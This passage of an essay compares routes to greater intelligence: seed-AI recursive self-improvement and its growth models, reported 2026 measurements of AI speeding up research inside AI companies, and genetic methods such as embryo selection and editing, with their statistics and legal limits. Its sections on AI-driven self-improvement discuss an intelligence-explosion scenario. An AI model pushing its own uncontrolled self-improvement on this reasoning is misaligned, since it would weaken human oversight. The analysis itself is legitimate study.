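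Yudkowsky's objection also applies much more strongly to some kinds of amplification than to others. He wrote that turning an average computer user into another Engelbart would probably require rewiring the brain directly. Genetic methods and implants are attempts to change the brain itself, so his argument about typewriters doesn't show that their effects would fail to compound. They face other obstacles, and the most obvious one for genetic methods is time.

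### How a seed AI was meant to close the loop

A seed AI would improve itself. It would examine its own design, find a change that would make it a better designer, test the new version and adopt it if it worked. The improved version would then look for the next change. People have improved their knowledge and methods, including the methods of science, but natural selection produced the brain that uses them, and nobody has redesigned it. Yudkowsky thought human progress had been fairly steady because people's improvements in knowledge and methods had not led to improvements in the brain's design.

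He concluded from this that a process good at improving other processes should either stall or explode when applied to itself, according to the summary of his 1 December 2008 post in *[SEQ RERUN] Recursive Self-Improvement*. Progress at anything like the human pace would be extraordinarily unlikely, because k would have to stay very close to 1.

The best example of a self-improving program then available was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the early 1980s. It used rules of thumb to design things such as fleets for a war game, and had other rules for inventing and changing rules. It won a national tournament with a fleet that human players considered ridiculous, but Yudkowsky pointed out in *Recursion, Magic* that its improvements to itself ran out. Lenat concluded that it had known too little about the world, and he spent the following decades entering common-sense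 knowledge into a database by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation plausible because it fitted his own view that small pieces of knowledge matter more than a clever design.

Today's AI models are not seed AIs in the original sense, because they can't read their own trained networks the way a programmer reads code. A model can help write the code for training its successor, suggest experiments and produce training data, but somebody then has to run the training. Each round of improvement therefore takes weeks or months of computing, whereas Yudkowsky imagined a program that might rewrite itself in hours.

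Chalmers made the requirement for an intelligence explosion more precise in 2010. He called a method of creating intelligence "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Having children is a way of creating human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since parents who get better at it do not produce geniuses. Chalmers allowed that genetic engineering might change this. He thought ordinary programming and machine learning probably were extendible. Deep learning has supported his view, since better versions of the same basic method have kept producing more capable models.

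An extendible method produces one step beyond human intelligence. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion also requires each increase in intelligence to bring a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the assumption a critic could most reasonably reject. For example, a mind that is 10% more intelligent might be only 5% better at designing minds.

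### Three kinds of growth

A simple equation shows how much depends on this assumption:

dI/dt = cI^p

Here, I is the ability of whoever is making the improvements, dI/dt is how fast it grows, and c is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent p describes how much faster a more able designer makes progress. If p is 0.5, a designer with four times the ability makes progress twice as fast. If p is 1, twice the ability gives twice the speed, and if p is 2, it gives four times the speed.

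Suppose that ability starts at 1 and is growing at a rate of 10% a year at the outset:

| Value of p | Ability after 10 years | After 19 years | After 50 years | Time needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 12 | Gets longer |
| 1 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 148 | Stays the same |
| 1.5 | 4 | 400 | No answer: the equation reaches infinity at 20 years | Gets shorter |

The three cases look alike for the first few years, so they are hard to tell apart from early data. With p below 1, ability keeps growing forever, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. With p equal to 1, ability grows exponentially, like money in a savings account. With p above 1, the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. No real ability can become infinite, so some limit that the equation leaves out must slow the growth before then.

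In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave an example of the explosive kind. Suppose engineers double the speed of computer chips every 18 months, and then suppose the engineers are programs running on those chips. The first doubling takes 18 months. The engineers now think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months, the third takes four and a half, and the total time never exceeds 36 months. This is the equation with p equal to 2. The example ignores chip factories, which take years to build however fast the engineers think.

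The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that for most of history the world's population grew faster the larger it was, which also corresponds to a p of about 2. More people had more ideas, and better ideas about farming fed more people. The pattern ended in the twentieth century, when richer families began having fewer children. Self-improvement evidently can compound in people, but it did so across all of humanity over thousands of years, by adding people rather than making each person cleverer.

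Research on a single technology often looks more like p below 1. Nicholas Bloom and other economists estimated in 2020 that keeping up the usual rate of progress in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The later researchers had far better computers, but the easiest improvements had already been made.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky treated the return on "cognitive reinvestment" as the central question. This return is how much ability a mind gains by using its present ability to improve itself. He had no measurement of it, and there is still no reliable one for people or machines.

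### One round in a generation

The length of each round matters as much as the size of the gain. Suppose an AI company improves its models by 10% every six months for 25 years. Those 50 rounds multiply ability by about 117, as in the earlier example of Good's machines. Now suppose people improve themselves by a genetic method, and each generation must grow up and become scientists before it can improve the method for the next. If a generation takes 25 years, there is time for only one round, which would have to multiply ability by about 117 to keep up.

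Laboratories might shorten the wait by repeating embryo selection over several generations of cells, if this becomes possible in people. But the same scientists would carry out every round, because no child would have grown up to improve the method between rounds.

The figure of 117 is less meaningful than it looks, because nobody knows how to compare gains in AI with gains in human intelligence. A company may count a 10% gain in benchmark scores, speed or cost per task. Geneticists measure gains in standard deviations, and no number of IQ points equals "117 times as intelligent". Modest differences between people can also have large effects. One exceptional mathematician may solve in a year a problem that a hundred average ones could not solve in their whole careers. So a single large genetic gain might be worth many small gains in AI, or very few.

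The difference in the number of rounds matters whatever the units. An AI company can correct a mistake in the next round, whereas the designers of a genetic treatment would wait decades to learn how well it had worked. Tools for thinking are an exception, because people can improve them every few months too. Engelbart's loop failed for reasons other than slow rounds.

### Measurements from 2026

Researchers were first able to look for compounding inside AI companies in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed attempt. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if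 the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is an index that combines models' scores on many benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (thezvi) quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

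An acceleration in AI progress shows compounding only if AI caused it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR tentatively estimated that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI helping with the research. Roughly, if progress has gone from one unit a year to two, it would have reached only about 1.2 without AI's help.

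Outsiders can't properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up might give other developers a roadmap.

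AI progress has also sped up before for a different reason. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best scores on its capabilities index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At the time, AI could do little research by itself. Progress may double in speed because researchers have found a productive new method. METR thought that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025.

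Even if AI caused the whole acceleration, one doubling would not show that the gains compound. A tool that made every researcher permanently twice as fast would double the rate of progress only once, as the optimising compiler does. Better evidence of compounding is that newer models seem to help more than older ones. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

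These reports came from informal polls and interviews, and the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The direction of the change is easier to believe than its reported size. If staff really are 12 times as productive but the company is progressing only twice as fast, most of the extra work is either unimportant or held up by something else.

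METR's time horizons support the same conclusion. In March 2025, models could complete tasks about an hour long half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the best public models now reach 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks. METR estimated the doubling time at about seven months in early 2025, compared with 3.6 months now. Doubling times would shorten like this if p were above 1. But AI companies were also spending far more each year, and the equation assumes that only ability changes. A tenfold increase in task length also isn't the same as a tenfold increase in intelligence.

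Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such tests favour tidy tasks with answers that a computer can check. He compares them with figures on real research work inside OpenAI and Google, where AI could reliably handle only much shorter tasks. Between June and October, the length of those tasks also grew more slowly than forecasters' extrapolations implied. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows fast improvement, but from a lower level. Between March and October, the share of research tasks that its agents completed alone rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

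Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. In its August risk report, the company said that its models had not reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

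On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, the company had said in a published document on Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Together they indicate that people with excellent information forecast compounding but have only partly observed it.

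Progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed over a year, which doesn't fit well with Yudkowsky's prediction that self-improvement would either stall or explode. He could fairly reply that he was describing a system that improves itself without help, and that people still do essential parts of this work.

### Computing power and experiments

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas. If a training run takes six weeks on all the chips a company can spare, a more intelligent researcher can choose a better run but still has to wait for it to finish. Training runs therefore slow the AI loop, as waiting for children to grow up slows the genetic loop, though the delay is far shorter. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026.

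Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence for the first stage, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. He thinks they are slight evidence for the last, because progress per unit of effort was also better than he had expected.

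The middle stage is the uncertain one. According to Davidson, extra labour has already roughly doubled the pace of research without faster growth in computing power. He thinks this refutes the strong view, argued by some economists, that extra labour will hardly speed up research unless computing power grows faster. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still appear later. Some of the best ideas may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them until the hardware was built. He concludes that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable".

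METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in computing power, data or new algorithms over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this, because its researchers changed their minds several times as they received more detailed information. thezvi gives the finding more weight, and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Davidson's caution seems more justified for predictions about an explosion, since a company can double its pace well before a bottleneck matters. Even without further acceleration, he expects fully automated AI research to double or triple the pace of progress.

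Work that AI can't do yet imposes a similar limit. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined why much faster coding need not speed up research by the same amount. If half of every project is coding and the other half is work that AI doesn't speed up, such as deciding what to try, even instantaneous coding can at most double the number of projects completed in a given time. Licklider's 1957 record of his own working day implies the same kind of limit.

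AI companies also buy most of their hardware from someone else, the same problem Yudkowsky identified in Engelbart's laboratory. An AI model that improves Anthropic's training methods does not directly improve the factories that make the company's chips. But better training methods have produced large gains on existing chips, whereas better text editing added little to what an existing brain could do.

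### Whether a loop with people in it is amplification

By Engelbart's definition, an AI researcher with a good model is an augmented person, because the model is an artefact and the researcher has learned methods for using it. Anthropic also follows his plan closely by giving new tools first to the programmers who build them, who then use them to build the next ones. METR learned that AI was accelerating research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone, and McCandlish's summary was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. Progress would slow drastically if Anthropic removed its researchers, so at present the researchers and the AI are a human-machine team.

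OpenAI has a rough measure of how much its researchers and their coding agents each contribute. It asked the researchers what share of the people on their team they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. In a separate question about the team's computing power, the median answer was 30%.

Yet the researchers' brains stay the same from one round to the next, and the gains that carry over are mostly in the model. Yudkowsky's criticism of Engelbart therefore still applies to the researchers. The AI loop avoids it only because a growing share of the thinking now happens in the model, which can be improved.

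That makes it difficult for people to remain essential to a loop that keeps accelerating. If people do a fifth of the work at their present speed, Licklider's limit caps the team at five times the speed of people working alone. To go faster, the company has to either give the models part of that fifth, which moves the project towards the direct route, or make the researchers more able, which a better model does not do by itself.

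## How far genetic methods could raise intelligence, and how soon

Genetic methods would make a later generation of researchers more intelligent but could not help current ones, whereas an AI company can improve its models every few months. Parents who use IVF can already choose among their embryos partly by predicted intelligence, though for a typical couple this adds a few IQ points at most. The methods that might add 50 points are still proposals, and each depends on a laboratory step that nobody has yet made work in people.

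### How geneticists predict intelligence from DNA

To build a polygenic score for intelligence, geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people who have taken cognitive tests. At each place where people's DNA commonly differs, they estimate how much better carriers of one variant do on the tests than carriers of the other. The difference is usually a small fraction of an IQ point. To score someone new, they add up the estimates for all the variants that person carries. One commercial score combines about seven million variants, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

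A polygenic score can predict ability without identifying its causes. In *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev explains that a score combines variants that affect the trait with others that are only correlated with it. For example, a variant with no effect on the brain may be common in a region with good schools. Its carriers do better on tests, so it raises their polygenic scores. It helps predict the results of strangers, but it is useless for choosing between two embryos that would grow up in the same family.

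*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (Lin and Plomin, 2025) applied a polygenic score to 10,000 white British children. By early adulthood, the score explained 12% of the variance (the square of the SD) in their cognitive ability, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, the square root of 0.12. Among people with the same score, IQ would still have an SD of about 14 points, compared with 15 in the whole population, so the score is a poor guide to any one person's IQ.

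### The gain from choosing one embryo

Each child inherits a random half of each parent's DNA, so embryos from the same couple have different scores. This shuffling produces about half of the genetic variance in a population, and the other half lies between families. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, and all of that comes from real effects of DNA, the SD of predicted IQ among sibling embryos is:

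15 × √(R² ÷ 2)

The expected gain from implanting the highest-scoring embryo, rather than a random one, is this SD multiplied by the expected maximum of n draws from a normal curve with an SD of 1. That maximum rises slowly as n increases. The tenth embryo has a one-in-ten chance of scoring higher than all the earlier ones, but the hundredth has a one-in-a-hundred chance, and when it does score higher, it usually raises the maximum by less.

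*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumed that predicted IQ would have an SD of 7.5 points among sibling embryos. A polygenic score that explains 12% of the variance in IQ gives an SD of only 3.7 points (15 × √0.06).

| Number of embryos | Expected maximum, in SDs | Gain with Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5-point SD | Gain with a score explaining 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
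| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 points | 2.1 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 11.9 |

*Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, compares 11.5 points to the difference between a clerical and a professional job. But an SD of 7.5 points requires a genetic score that explains half the variance in IQ, and nobody has one. The larger figures are best read as estimates of what embryo selection could do with much better genetic knowledge. Shulman and Bostrom thought that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects over the next fifty years.

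A gain of 5.7 points would be hard to notice in one child but would matter more across many, because a small rise in the average greatly increases the proportion of very high scorers. Roughly 100,000 babies a year are born through IVF in the United States. If their average IQ would otherwise be 100 and each gained 5.7 points, about 440 of them would score above 145, instead of about 135. They would be valuable people to have, but none would be beyond the existing human range.

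### Tests on brothers and sisters

The 5.7-point figure assumes that the whole 12% comes from the direct effects of a person's own DNA. According to the historian Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, a score for how long people stay in education explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans, but only about 5% among siblings. If a score for intelligence lost accuracy in the same proportion, the gain from ten embryos would fall to about 3.3 points.

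In November 2025, *nucleus genomics faces criticism as it and other firms promise embryo optimization* (2025) quoted a warning that companies' headline results would be large overestimates unless they tested their scores within families. Companies have since reported such tests. Nucleus Genomics, a New York company that scores IVF embryos, released a set of models called Vitruvian in September 2026. Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reports that the company tested its intelligence score on about 40,000 siblings in UK Biobank, a large British medical database, and that the score accounted for about 19% of the variance in underlying ability between siblings.

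Researchers at another company that sells a score compared 4,642 pairs of siblings from the same database. Their score's correlation with test results was 0.41 in the population and 0.36 within families, a drop of 12%. The same drop would reduce the 5.7-point gain to 5.0. The researchers deliberately left out data on education, which may explain why their score lost much less predictive power than the one Merchant described.

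Both companies' accuracy figures include a correction for an unreliable test. UK Biobank measured reasoning with 13 questions that took a few minutes, and people who take such a short test twice often get different results. The second company's score explains about 13% of the variance in the test results within families. After the correction, it explains about 21% of the variance in underlying ability, which raises the expected gain from ten embryos from 5.8 to 7.4 points.

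The correction is reasonable, because parents presumably care about a child's ability and not about luck on a short quiz. It assumes that the quiz measures the same ability as a full set of tests. That assumption looks sound, because the score did nearly as well among 736 pairs of American siblings who had taken ten different tests. But outsiders cannot fully check the result, because the company keeps secret how it builds the score.

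### Losses in the clinic

Embryo losses limit how much IVF patients could gain from selection. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the writer Gwern Branwen says patients typically have about five embryos to choose from. The best may not survive freezing, and the second-best may fail to implant. Selecting with a 2016 genetic score would have added about three IQ points if every couple had ten embryos and lost none. Using records from two groups of real patients, Branwen estimated gains of 0.39 and 0.68 points with the same score.

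If the gain from today's scores fell by the same proportion, it would shrink from 5.7 points to about one point for an average patient. Young patients with many healthy embryos would do much better. Choosing by score may also mean passing over the embryo that looks healthiest under the microscope, which clinics normally implant first.

No child whose parents chose the embryo by polygenic score has reached adulthood yet. Branwen dates the first such birth to mid-2020, so the oldest child is about six. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review of embryo testing, calls the practice experimental and notes that most of the data come from models rather than clinical outcomes.

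### What companies promise

Kian Sadeghi, the founder of Nucleus, wrote that the company's intelligence model could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". That number is the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Without the test, a couple would get an average embryo rather than the lowest-scoring one, so 14 points is about twice the expected benefit. The company's own white paper estimates the gain over an average embryo at about 7 points with ten embryos, or about 5 with five. The formula gives nearly the same answer for ten embryos (1.54 × 15 × √(0.19 ÷ 2) = 7.1), so the company's calculation is sound.

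In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, a US industry watchdog, concluded that Nucleus had overstated its accuracy in predicting disease risk, height, IQ and eye colour. The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026) reports that the company planned to appeal. One of the watchdog's objections was that Nucleus had not shown it could find the most intelligent embryo in a group, which is much harder than achieving a gain on average. Siblings' IQs have a standard deviation of about 11 points. If Nucleus's score is as accurate as the company claims, the higher-scoring of two embryos would grow up to be the more intelligent only about 64% of the time.

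The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening, but some do. A Californian patient told CBS News, in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*, that she had paid Nucleus about $10,000, mainly in the hope of having a healthy baby.

### How much better the scores could get

In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, Gusev makes the strongest statistical case against high expectations. A large study of siblings estimated that common genetic variants can explain at most 14% of the variance in cognitive test scores within families. Gusev calculates that even a polygenic score capturing all of that variance would allow a gain of only about 6 IQ points when selecting from ten embryos. For comparison, one person's results on two IQ tests taken a month apart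 differ by 8 points on average.

The companies' figures of 19% and 21% are higher than this ceiling, but they include a correction for unreliable tests and Gusev's figure does not. Without that correction, the second company's score explains 13%, just below his maximum. Companies may therefore have little left to gain from common variants. Rare variants could add something, but geneticists would need complete genomes from very many people to measure their effects.

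Gusev also describes a UK Biobank result in which variants associated with higher ability in their carriers tended to be associated with lower ability in the carriers' children. The correlation between the two sets of effects was −0.59. He doubts that the variants really help carriers and harm their children. He takes the result as a sign of some distortion in the data that geneticists don't yet understand, which may also affect the scores.

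The scores work best for people of European ancestry, who supplied most of the data. In an American sample, the second company's score kept about 66% of its predictive strength among African Americans and 59% among East Asian Americans, though the East Asian American group was small. Since the gain from selection is proportional to the score's strength, a couple from either group could expect a gain at least a third smaller. Live Science (2026) reports that nobody has set a standard for how accurate a score must be before companies may use it to select embryos.

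### Stronger methods and what each one lacks

Choosing among ten embryos uses very little of the genetic variation a couple could pass on. Researchers have proposed several ways to use more of it. The gains in the first four rows below assume a score that explains 20% of the variance, which is close to what the companies report.

| Method | Possible gain | Missing step |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of 10 embryos | 7 points | None |
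| Choosing the best of 500 embryos | 14 points | Growing human eggs in large numbers |
| Choosing the better chromosome from each pair | About 25 points | Reading or moving chromosomes without destroying the cell |
| Five rounds of choosing the best of 10 | Up to 36 points | Turning embryo cells into eggs and sperm, over and over |
| Editing embryos | Depends on the number of edits | Finding the variants that matter and changing many of them safely |
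| Editing adult brains | 30 to 45 points at best, according to tsvibt | Getting the editor into enough brain cells |

**Eggs grown from stem cells.** Men produce practically unlimited sperm, so the number of eggs limits the number of embryos. If a laboratory could turn a woman's skin cells into stem cells and those into eggs, a couple might have hundreds of embryos. The benefit of each extra embryo would soon shrink. At the 2016 price of about $200 to test each embryo, going from 500 embryos to 1,000 would cost another $100,000 and add about one IQ point.

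Japanese researchers grew mouse eggs from skin cells in 2016 and bred healthy pups from them. Human eggs have proved harder to make. In 2025 a team in Oregon put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs, then induced them to discard half their chromosomes, as a normal egg does. Only about one in eleven of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and their chromosomes were abnormal. The method also uses up one donated egg for every new one, so it would not increase the number of eggs available to a couple. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first birth from stem-cell eggs or sperm in the mid-2030s, according to the EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*.

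**Repeated selection.** Breeders improve animals by selecting the best in each generation, and a laboratory could in theory do the same with human embryos without waiting for each generation to grow up. Shulman and Bostrom described a cycle in which scientists would score a batch of embryos, take stem cells from the best, turn those cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, and combine them to make the next batch. Five rounds would take two and a half years. A comment on *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection* traces the idea to an earlier article, published in 1998 by the geneticists Chris Haley and Peter Visscher.

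Five rounds of selection would add less than five times as much as one, because the surviving lines become more alike and leave less genetic variation to select from. The lines would also become inbred unless scientists began with many donors, and a child descended from many donors would be less closely related to the parents who raised it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* put the gain from five rounds at under 65 IQ points, but it optimistically assumed a standard deviation of 7.5 points.

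tsvibt prefers a shorter cycle that repeats only meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, without making an embryo in every round. If someone learned to induce meiosis in cells that keep growing in a dish, tsvibt thinks the whole process might take a few months and cost very roughly $100,000. Nobody has yet done this with human cells.

**Chromosome selection.** A person has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on one from each pair, usually after the two have swapped some segments. An ordinary embryo therefore gets a mix of its parents' better and worse chromosomes, and the differences largely cancel out. Choosing the better chromosome from every pair would avoid this. A couple has 46 pairs between them, and each choice adds on average 0.8 times the SD that the pair contributes. If all pairs contribute equally, the total gain is 0.8 × √46, or about 5.4 times the SD among ordinary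 sibling embryos. A couple would need tens of millions of ordinary embryos to find one that good.

Laboratories can read the DNA of a sperm cell only by destroying it. To get around this, scientists would need to infer a living cell's contents without opening it, or pick out single chromosomes and assemble them in a new cell. Branwen regarded this as only a theoretical possibility, but estimated that it could raise intelligence by about two standard deviations at once if somebody found a way to do it.

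### Editing embryos and adults

Gene editing could add variants that neither parent carries. However, most variants in a polygenic score are only markers. People inherit long stretches of DNA together, so a variant with no effect of its own can predict ability because it is usually inherited with a nearby one that affects the brain. Selecting a whole embryo brings both variants, but editing only the marker would not change ability.

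Suppose each correct edit adds a fifth of an IQ point and geneticists pick the right variant half the time. A gain of 15 points would then take 150 edits to one embryo. Existing tools can make a few, and each edit risks deleting or rearranging DNA or changing only some of the embryo's cells. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins after editing a single gene in their embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. The resulting edits were not the ones he had planned. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

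If doctors could edit genes in adult brains, raising intelligence would not require waiting for a new generation. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease using a gene editor designed for his mutation. That treatment had to correct one variant in the liver, which readily takes up the particles that carry the editor through the blood. A treatment for intelligence would have to change many variants in billions of brain cells, and the blood-brain barrier keeps most such particles out.

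The benefit would also be smaller than in an embryo. Many of the genes act only while the brain is growing, and an adult brain is past its most important periods of learning. tsvibt therefore calls a gain of two or three SDs an optimistic ceiling. Even that would make an average adult unusually able, or an excellent scientist unequalled, so the method would be extremely valuable if it worked. But many imperfect edits would harm a healthy person's brain, which is a good reason to doubt that anyone will try it soon.

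### The fifty-point estimate

tsvibt estimates that a powerful enough genetic method could add more than 50 IQ points, and gives the sum behind the figure. Suppose that scientists produce a genome whose polygenic score is 10 SDs above average. A score that explains more than 12% of the variance has a correlation with IQ of at least a third. The expected IQ is then at least 3.3 SDs above average, which is 50 points.

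The result depends heavily on how much of the score reflects real effects:

| Assumption about the score | Expected gain from 10 SDs of selection |
|---|---|
| It explains 12%, all through direct effects | 52 points |
| It explains 12%, but keeps 88% of its strength within families | 46 points |
| It explains 12%, but loses as much as the education score | 30 points |
| It explains 20% of underlying ability within families | 67 points |

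The companies' results make the higher figures more plausible than they were when tsvibt wrote. But for the children of average parents, a gain of 50 points would mean an IQ of about 150, which about 1 person in 2,300 already has. Reaching tsvibt's target of 7 SDs above average would require parents to contribute most of the other 55 points, or scientists to select much more strongly.

The calculation is a linear extrapolation far beyond the data. It assumes that effects are additive, meaning each variant adds the same amount whatever other variants a person carries. Additive models fit people within the normal range well, but the highest scorer in a sample of half a million lies about 4.6 SDs above average. A score 10 SDs above average would occur by chance about once in 10²³ people, and only about 10¹¹ people have ever lived. Variants that help on their own might do harm when combined with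 thousands of others that have the same effect.

Plant breeding gives some reason for optimism. University of Illinois researchers began selecting maize for oil in 1896, and over about a hundred generations they raised the oil content from about 5% to over 20%, far outside the original range. However, they grew plants in every generation and kept only those that thrived. Repeated selection in a dish would rely on the same score throughout, and no one would grow up between rounds to reveal errors in it. The score would also become less accurate with each round, because meiosis separates some markers from the variants they track.

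**Effects on other traits.** A variant that affects intelligence may also affect many other traits. *Disorder-Specific Genetic Effects Drive the Associations Between Psychopathology and Cognitive Functioning* compared siblings and found that those with higher genetic scores for autism had slightly higher cognitive ability at age 16. If the genetic scores for two traits correlate at only 0.1, moving one by 10 SDs moves the other by 1 SD. Selection for intelligence might therefore noticeably raise the chance of some conditions.

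Most known associations between intelligence and other traits are favourable. The second company found that American children with higher intelligence scores had fewer attention problems and no more autistic symptoms than others, and in general the genetic variants linked to higher intelligence are also linked to better health. Branwen recommends selecting on many traits at once, so that scientists can reject a genome that scores well for intelligence but badly for something else, though this works only for side effects that somebody has already measured.

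A cell's DNA carries chemical marks that help determine which genes are active. An egg and a sperm carry different patterns of marks, and an embryo needs both to develop normally. Stem cells that have spent months in a dish tend to have the wrong pattern, even if their DNA sequence is correct. Faulty marks are one reason cloning so often fails. The scientists who cloned Dolly the sheep got one lamb from 277 reconstructed eggs.

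tsvibt calls this the main bottleneck, because scientists neither fully know which marks a healthy embryo needs nor how to produce them. One way round it might be to use chromosomes from natural eggs, sperm or newly fertilised embryos, whose marks are already correct. That would suit chromosome selection better than a process that keeps cells in culture for many rounds. This obstacle differs from the other two in that it blocks the method completely, whereas a failure of additivity or a side effect might only reduce the benefit.

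Fifty points is a reasonable estimate of how much strong selection could raise IQ if the biology worked and genetic effects stayed additive. It is much less certain than the estimate of a few points from embryo selection, which scientists can check against existing siblings.

### Algernon's law

If a small change to the brain would make people more intelligent, it seems odd that evolution hasn't already made it. This objection is called Algernon's law, after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant for only a few months. tsvibt's version of the law is that any change evolution could have made but didn't would not, on balance, have helped people pass on their genes. A change that would increase intelligence must therefore have some disadvantage or have been out of evolution's reach.

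The law is most convincing for drugs. Suppose a pill worked by raising the level of a chemical the body already makes. Many mutations could have done the same, and if the higher level had made people cleverer without drawbacks, nearly everyone would probably carry such a mutation by now.

But some of the old drawbacks no longer matter much. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, which was a serious burden for people who often went hungry, but most people in rich countries now eat more than they need. A baby with a large head once put its mother's life at risk, but surgeons can now deliver it by caesarean section. People may also accept drawbacks that natural selection acts against. For example, a variant that made its carriers better mathematicians but left them with fewer children would gradually disappear, though many parents might be happy to choose it.

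Evolution has also left some improvements unfinished. New mutations appear in every generation, and most of those that affect the brain do slight harm. Natural selection is too weak to remove them all, because a variant that lowers IQ by a tenth of a point barely affects how many children someone has, so everyone carries many of them. Scientists who chose genomes with fewer of these mutations would be removing them as natural selection does, but much faster.

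The law does not apply to embryo selection, because selection combines variants that people already carry, and those who have unusually many of the favourable ones are generally healthy. There is therefore little reason to doubt the first 20 or 30 IQ points on the law's account. But that gives no assurance about a genome 10 SDs above average, because none has ever evolved.

### What the law allows

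US federal law does not restrict choosing embryos by polygenic score, but British clinics may not do it. Countries are much stricter about changing an embryo's DNA and then starting a pregnancy with it. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 countries prohibited this, a few of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it.

The American ban is indirect. Since December 2015, Congress has used the annual budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop the agency from considering any trial involving an embryo with a deliberate heritable change. A trial can't legally begin without the agency's review, so the rule works as a ban as long as Congress renews it. Scientists may still edit embryos in the laboratory with private money. Britain allows licensed research on embryos for up to 14 days but forbids clinics to implant edited ones, with an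 exception for replacing faulty mitochondria, which carry a small amount of their own DNA. EU rules forbid trials of gene therapies that change a person's heritable DNA. After He's experiment, China made implanting an edited embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly with editing in mind, so it is less clear how they would apply to repeated selection or chromosome selection, which rearrange natural variants without rewriting any DNA. A US clinic would probably still need the FDA's permission to start a pregnancy with laboratory-grown eggs. Adult brain editing would not change the genes a person passes on, so regulators would treat it like other gene therapies. They would have to weigh its risks against its benefits, which for a healthy volunteer would not include curing a disease.

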